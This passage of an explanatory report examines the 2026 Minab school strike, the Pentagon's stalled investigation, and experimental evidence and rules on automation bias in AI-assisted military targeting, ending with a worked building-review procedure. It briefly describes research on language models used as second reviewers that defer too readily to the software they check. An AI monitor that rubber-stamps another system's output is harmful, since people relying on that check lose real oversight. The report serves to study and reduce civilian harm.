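President Trump initially blamed Iran, then said he was not certain who was responsible, and later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*. Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that "we never target civilians", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His statement denies a deliberate attack on civilians but does not address the charge that the target was inadequately verified. By 12 March the military had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, an official told Michigan Public (2026).

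In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active IRGC cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The satellite images contradict this if he meant the school was still inside the base's perimeter. Even a school inside a base would remain a civilian object unless it met the legal test for a military objective. Its location would matter when assessing proportionality and Iran's duty to keep civilians away from military sites where feasible.

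In June Trump said of the strike that "mistakes are made". In July he told Fox News he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened, although one of CNN's sources said officials had known within days. CNN also reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of September, the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

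In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the result. In June, senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until he submitted the investigation, as ABC News reported in *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again in July.

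Officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, people familiar with the discussions said Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon maintained the investigation was ongoing. As of 4 December 2026, there was no news of the report's release.

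There was also no news by then of a final law requiring the Pentagon to hand over the report. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft is also meant to force the release of this and other investigations of civilian harm. Under the House wording, the Pentagon could put off the deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished, and there would be no guarantee that the public would see the report.

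## Measures against automation bias: trials and rules

Armed forces can try to reduce automation bias by changing what targeters see and when, how they train, and who checks their work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments from the previous ten years, with 19,774 participants, almost half of them from Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey. Eleven experiments concerned healthcare, and six used defence tasks such as managing uncrewed vehicles. Romeo and Conti conclude that explaining a machine's output is often not enough to help people catch its errors, and that getting people to check for themselves is more promising.

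The most common measure in these experiments was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations. A remedy that made officers reject every recommendation would look successful by that measure alone, so a useful trial also has to count the correct recommendations they reject.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An analyst who reads the label "weapons store" on her screen before she looks at the building is likely to start from that label and look for evidence to support it. If she writes down her own answer before she sees the label, she can compare the two.

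In a 2021 trial by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients in meals with help from an AI. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. Others had to wait for the suggestion or ask for it. These obstacles reduced agreement with wrong suggestions significantly more than explanations or statements of the AI's uncertainty did. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with the obstacles as without them. But participants found the obstacles tiring and preferred the simpler displays, so an army that chose software by user preference might reject the safer version.

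Agudo and colleagues found a similar effect of order when 80 people, and then 160 more, judged a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

The evidence from doctors is more mixed. Cabitza and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, and found that showing the AI's answer first improved their accuracy but made wrong advice more harmful. When the doctors judged first, some clung to their own answer, and others trusted the AI too much after its answer matched theirs. Clinging to a first answer is relatively safe when the software nominates a building as a target, but dangerous when it warns of civilians in a house that the officer has already recorded as empty. A force might therefore hide nominations until the officer has judged the building, but show warnings about civilians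 at once.

Answering before seeing the machine's answer does not prevent people from deferring to it. Holbrook's participants all answered first, and still reversed most of the identifications that the robot disputed, because they had nothing left to check. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates, found that participants gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own unaided estimate. Averaging can be sensible when two equally good estimates have independent errors. But if an analyst counts twelve people in a house and the software counts four, she needs to find out why the counts differ rather than record the average of eight.

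Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion takes time. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 40 people, giving participants less time to decide after the AI's suggestion appeared made them rely on it more, while giving them longer to look beforehand encouraged them to trust themselves. None of the trials that compared answering first with seeing the AI's answer first used a military task. Holbrook's missile simulation and the aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues gave to West Point cadets were military, but all participants answered first, so neither could test the effect of doing so.

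### Reliability figures and explanations

In Wang, Jamieson and Hollands's combat simulation, knowing how reliable an automated aid was helped people rely on it appropriately. A targeting officer might find it useful to know, for example, that six of the software's last ten "weapons store" labels in this town were right. Getting that figure takes a lot of work, because someone must establish what each of the ten buildings really was.

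Tatasciore and Loft found a less encouraging result in a study where 160 undergraduates managed simulated uncrewed vehicles. Feedback meant to calibrate the participants' trust did not help them recognise wrong recommendations. The two results are compatible, since an officer can learn from a reliability figure how often to expect errors, but not which label is wrong. In a defence task with 40 people and an imperfect warning system, Sato and colleagues also found that participants in the high-risk condition trusted the system more, regardless of its actual reliability.

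Explanations of an AI's reasoning often make a bad recommendation more convincing, although they are meant to help people spot it. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some of 92 radiologists heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The heatmaps helped only when the AI was right and tended to encourage over-diagnosis when it was wrong, although the overall differences between groups were not significant. In a study of 220 psychiatrists, very simple explanations were the most misleading. Cecil and colleagues found, in a study of 1,403 people choosing job candidates, that elaborate explanations can fail too, because they take effort to absorb.

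Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's route took much less work than finding one's own. In targeting, such an explanation could link to the dated photograph and the intercepted call behind a label, because a statement like "92 per cent match with known stores" gives an officer no evidence to check.

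Correcting the machine also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. Targeting software would have the same fault if it let an operator approve a building as a target with one click but required a written justification to reject it.

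These trials may exaggerate how prone professionals are to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the strongest evidence of the bias came largely from online workers with no stake in the task, or from experts doing unfamiliar work. Experts doing something like their own jobs showed much weaker bias or none. The risk should therefore be lower among military analysts who have time and care about the result, but perhaps not among those given hundreds of names a day.

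### Training and personal accountability

Warning people that a system makes mistakes can lead them to check it more. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who had learned that it could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more made better decisions.

People may learn more from experiencing a system's errors than from hearing about them, but the order in which they see its strengths and weaknesses matters. In a trial by Nourani and colleagues with 116 people, those who saw a system's strengths first relied on it too much and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated it. A course for targeters would therefore need to include both successes and failures, in roughly the proportions they will meet in the field. Targeters would also need to repeat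 it whenever engineers retrain the software.

Training in the underlying task also seems to protect people against automation bias. Bond and colleagues had 30 physicians read heart traces, sometimes with a wrong automated diagnosis. The wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy from 85 to 42 per cent among cardiology fellows and from 86 to 27 per cent among the other doctors. The fellows did better, but they were still wrong more often than right. Skill of this kind takes years to acquire, and an army that uses software so that it can employ fewer experienced analysts will have less of it.

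Trials offer little support for making people personally answerable. Kupfer's participants did not check significantly more when the researchers emphasised their responsibility, and Mosier's attempt to make pilots more accountable also failed to change their performance. Romeo and Conti conclude that the evidence does not support accountability as a remedy, and recommend making checks less laborious. A better argument for accountability is that a commander who expects to answer for a rushed process will allow more time, but these trials tested only the person at the screen.

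### Planting known errors

A force could insert target folders it knows are wrong into a reviewer's normal work and record whether she catches them. Airports test screeners this way by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags.

Planted errors can also keep reviewers looking for mistakes. If one real recommendation in 100 is wrong, an officer may check for days without finding one. Adding four planted errors to every 100 folders raises the share of wrong ones to about one in 20. Lyell and Coiera found that people catch more failures when a machine's accuracy varies, which is some indirect support for this.

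The results would also show what share of errors reviewers miss, though a precise estimate takes many planted errors. An officer who misses 20 of 50 has a measured miss rate of 40 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from 28 to 54 per cent.

The planted errors have to resemble the software's own. If they are all mistyped addresses, officers will learn to check addresses and may still approve the baker who delivers bread to fighters as a target. Planting errors adds about 4 per cent to the reviewing, plus the work of preparing the folders. The force also needs a reliable way to withdraw each planted folder once the officer has decided, so that it never reaches a pilot. There appear to be no published trials with targeting staff.

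### Independent evidence and the case against a strike

A second reviewer who sees the same evidence as the first is more likely to repeat the first's errors. The case for giving the second reviewer new evidence rests more on this reasoning than on trials with people who select targets. Getting new evidence takes another analyst's time or a drone that others also need.

The second reviewer could be a program, but it might accept the output of the software it is supposed to check too readily. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines this risk with language models that look for security flaws in computer code and can see another program's findings. It tests remedies from research on people, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees those findings.

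A person or software can also be assigned to look for reasons not to strike. After the Kabul strike, Said recommended giving a person this role. Yee-Kuang Heng similarly proposes stronger "challenge functions" in decisions about whether to go to war to help manage automation bias, but does not present them as a tested remedy. Palantir's additions to Maven after Minab use software for part of this role.

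Two findings suggest how such a tool might fail. In five experiments on spotting objects in images, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing what an AI had missed than rejecting its false alarms. An officer will therefore probably notice if the tool wrongly identifies a school, but may miss a school that the tool overlooks. In a study by Selten and colleagues, 124 police officers followed an AI's recommendations mainly when these agreed with their own judgement. A commander already sure of his target might likewise dismiss the tool's warning. Requiring a written answer to each warning would make that harder. If the tool gave warnings about 100 of 1,000 targets and each answer took half an hour, the answers would take 50 hours in total.

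### The rules that address over-reliance

States have written several rules about over-reliance on AI, but the binding ones mostly do not apply to targeting software.

| Instrument | Legal force | Does it cover targeting decision support? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Yes | Training in a system's capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias |
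| UN expert group's text on autonomous weapons (2026) | Not binding | No | Human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk |
| US Directive 3000.09 (January 2023 version) | Binding within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | Weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", and trained operators |
| UK defence AI policy (2022 and 2024) | Binding within the Ministry of Defence | Yes | That the relevant people understand AI systems and their outputs |
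| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law | No | Systems designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias |

The Political Declaration began as an American initiative, and Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Its training provision covers people who approve the use of military AI as well as those who operate it, so it should apply to the commander who signs a target list.

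The American directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those that cue or prioritise targets for an operator. It therefore covers a Patriot's display more clearly than a planning platform such as Maven. The British policy, set out mainly in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* and the later directive JSP 936, is broader because it concerns AI throughout defence. Either ministry can change its own rules without legislative approval.

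The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems in areas such as healthcare and education, as TechTarget's *What is automation bias* explains. Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, which few laws do. It also requires two competent people to separately confirm any match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, such as military software that nominates people for attack.

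The UN group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. Its draft of May 2025 called on states to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as much as possible. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called on them to "prevent and mitigate" it instead. Dropping "detect" may have weakened the text, because a force cannot detect the bias without measuring how its operators behave, though the December draft also asked for realistic simulations and training.

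Support for negotiating on the basis of that draft grew from over 40 states to over 70 during the group's session in March 2026, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after late changes. In *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, which lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

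It is unclear whether the clause on automation bias survived. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, describing the report to a preparatory meeting. He mentioned measures to reduce risk and a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects, but not automation bias. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

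The treaty's Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. They will also recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for in October.

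A binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not apply to Lavender or Maven, because a person approves each attack. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states: add decision-support systems to the talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or make no special arrangements. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed. Armed forces already have a duty to verify targets, whatever software they use.

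### Do the rules require what has worked?

The rules rely heavily on training and awareness, which the evidence only partly supports. A warning about errors made Kupfer's participants check more, but Skitka's students had also been warned and still followed about two-thirds of their aid's wrong recommendations. A system could satisfy much of Article 14's wording on automation bias merely by allowing its user to "remain aware" of it, without changing what the user does.

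None of the five instruments specifically requires a person to record a judgement before seeing the machine's output, although that measure has some of the best experimental support. The EU's two-person check comes closest to an independent review, but it does not require the second person to have new evidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about writing any one remedy into law. The trials that had people judge before seeing the machine's recommendation used meals, medical images and court cases, and the measure had drawbacks in some of them. General wording lets an air-defence crew and a target-development cell choose different methods. Rather than prescribe a method, rules could require each force to measure how many wrong recommendations its reviewers catch, and to change its procedure if they catch too few. The references to reliability and traceability that the UN group deleted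 would have supported such a requirement.

### A review procedure for one building

Suppose software nominates the two-storey building at the edge of town as a weapons store. The procedure below combines several of the remedies. The times are invented, and the elapsed time is shorter than the total staff time because some people work in parallel.

| Step | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
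| Blind assessment | An analyst studies dated images and intercepted calls with the software's label hidden. She records what she thinks the building is, how sure she is and who may be inside. | 30 minutes |
| Search for civilian use | Meanwhile a challenger, who has seen neither the label nor the analyst's answer, looks for evidence outside the folder, such as recent images, business listings and people who know the town. | 45 minutes |
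| Comparison | Both see the software's output, its sources and its record on similar buildings. Anyone who changes her answer writes down the evidence that changed it. | 20 minutes (two people) |
| Decision | The challenger argues against the strike before the commander and the lawyer. The commander records the harm and the advantage he expects, and decides whether the harm would be excessive. | 45 minutes (three people) |
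| Final check | Just before release, the analyst and a sensor operator look for anything that has changed. | 20 minutes (two people) |

In this example, the analyst sees trucks unloading at night and writes "probably military, 60 per cent sure, upstairs unknown". The challenger finds a listing for a flour wholesaler at the address. The software then labels the building military with a score of 0.87, based on the same trucks and a four-year-old database entry. The label therefore adds very little to the analyst's assessment, and it doesn't explain the listing. The commander keeps the building off the target list until a drone has watched the next delivery.

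The person making the blind assessment and the challenger conducting the search each judge independently, before they can copy the software or each other. The commander also judges independently, weighing the harm against the advantage without any software rating of whether the attack is proportionate.

The procedure takes 160 minutes of staff time and about 80 minutes from start to finish, not counting the wait for the drone. In a quicker review, one analyst might read the folder for 15 minutes with the label showing, and the commander and lawyer might spend five minutes each before the same final check, for a total of 45 minutes of staff time. For 100 buildings, the fuller procedure would take about 267 hours of staff time, compared with 75 for the quicker one.

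The case for the extra 192 hours depends on how many mistakes they prevent. Suppose five of the 100 buildings are civilian and the quick review misses three of them. If the blind assessment reduces the misses to two and the challenger catches one of those, the procedure spares two civilian buildings and takes about 96 extra staff hours for each. A commander would find it hard to call that unfeasible for buildings that will still be there next week. If only one building in 1,000 were civilian, the same procedure would take about 4,800 extra hours for each one spared, and the commander might reasonably reserve the challenger for buildings that are near homes or have old records.

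The crew watching men load tubes onto a pickup truck cannot do all this in fifteen minutes. The software could still delay its label by ten seconds while the operator says aloud what she sees, and a colleague could spend the next few minutes looking only for signs that the tubes are drainpipes. Cao's results suggest that the crew should also leave some time between seeing the label and deciding, because people rely more on a suggestion when they have to decide quickly.
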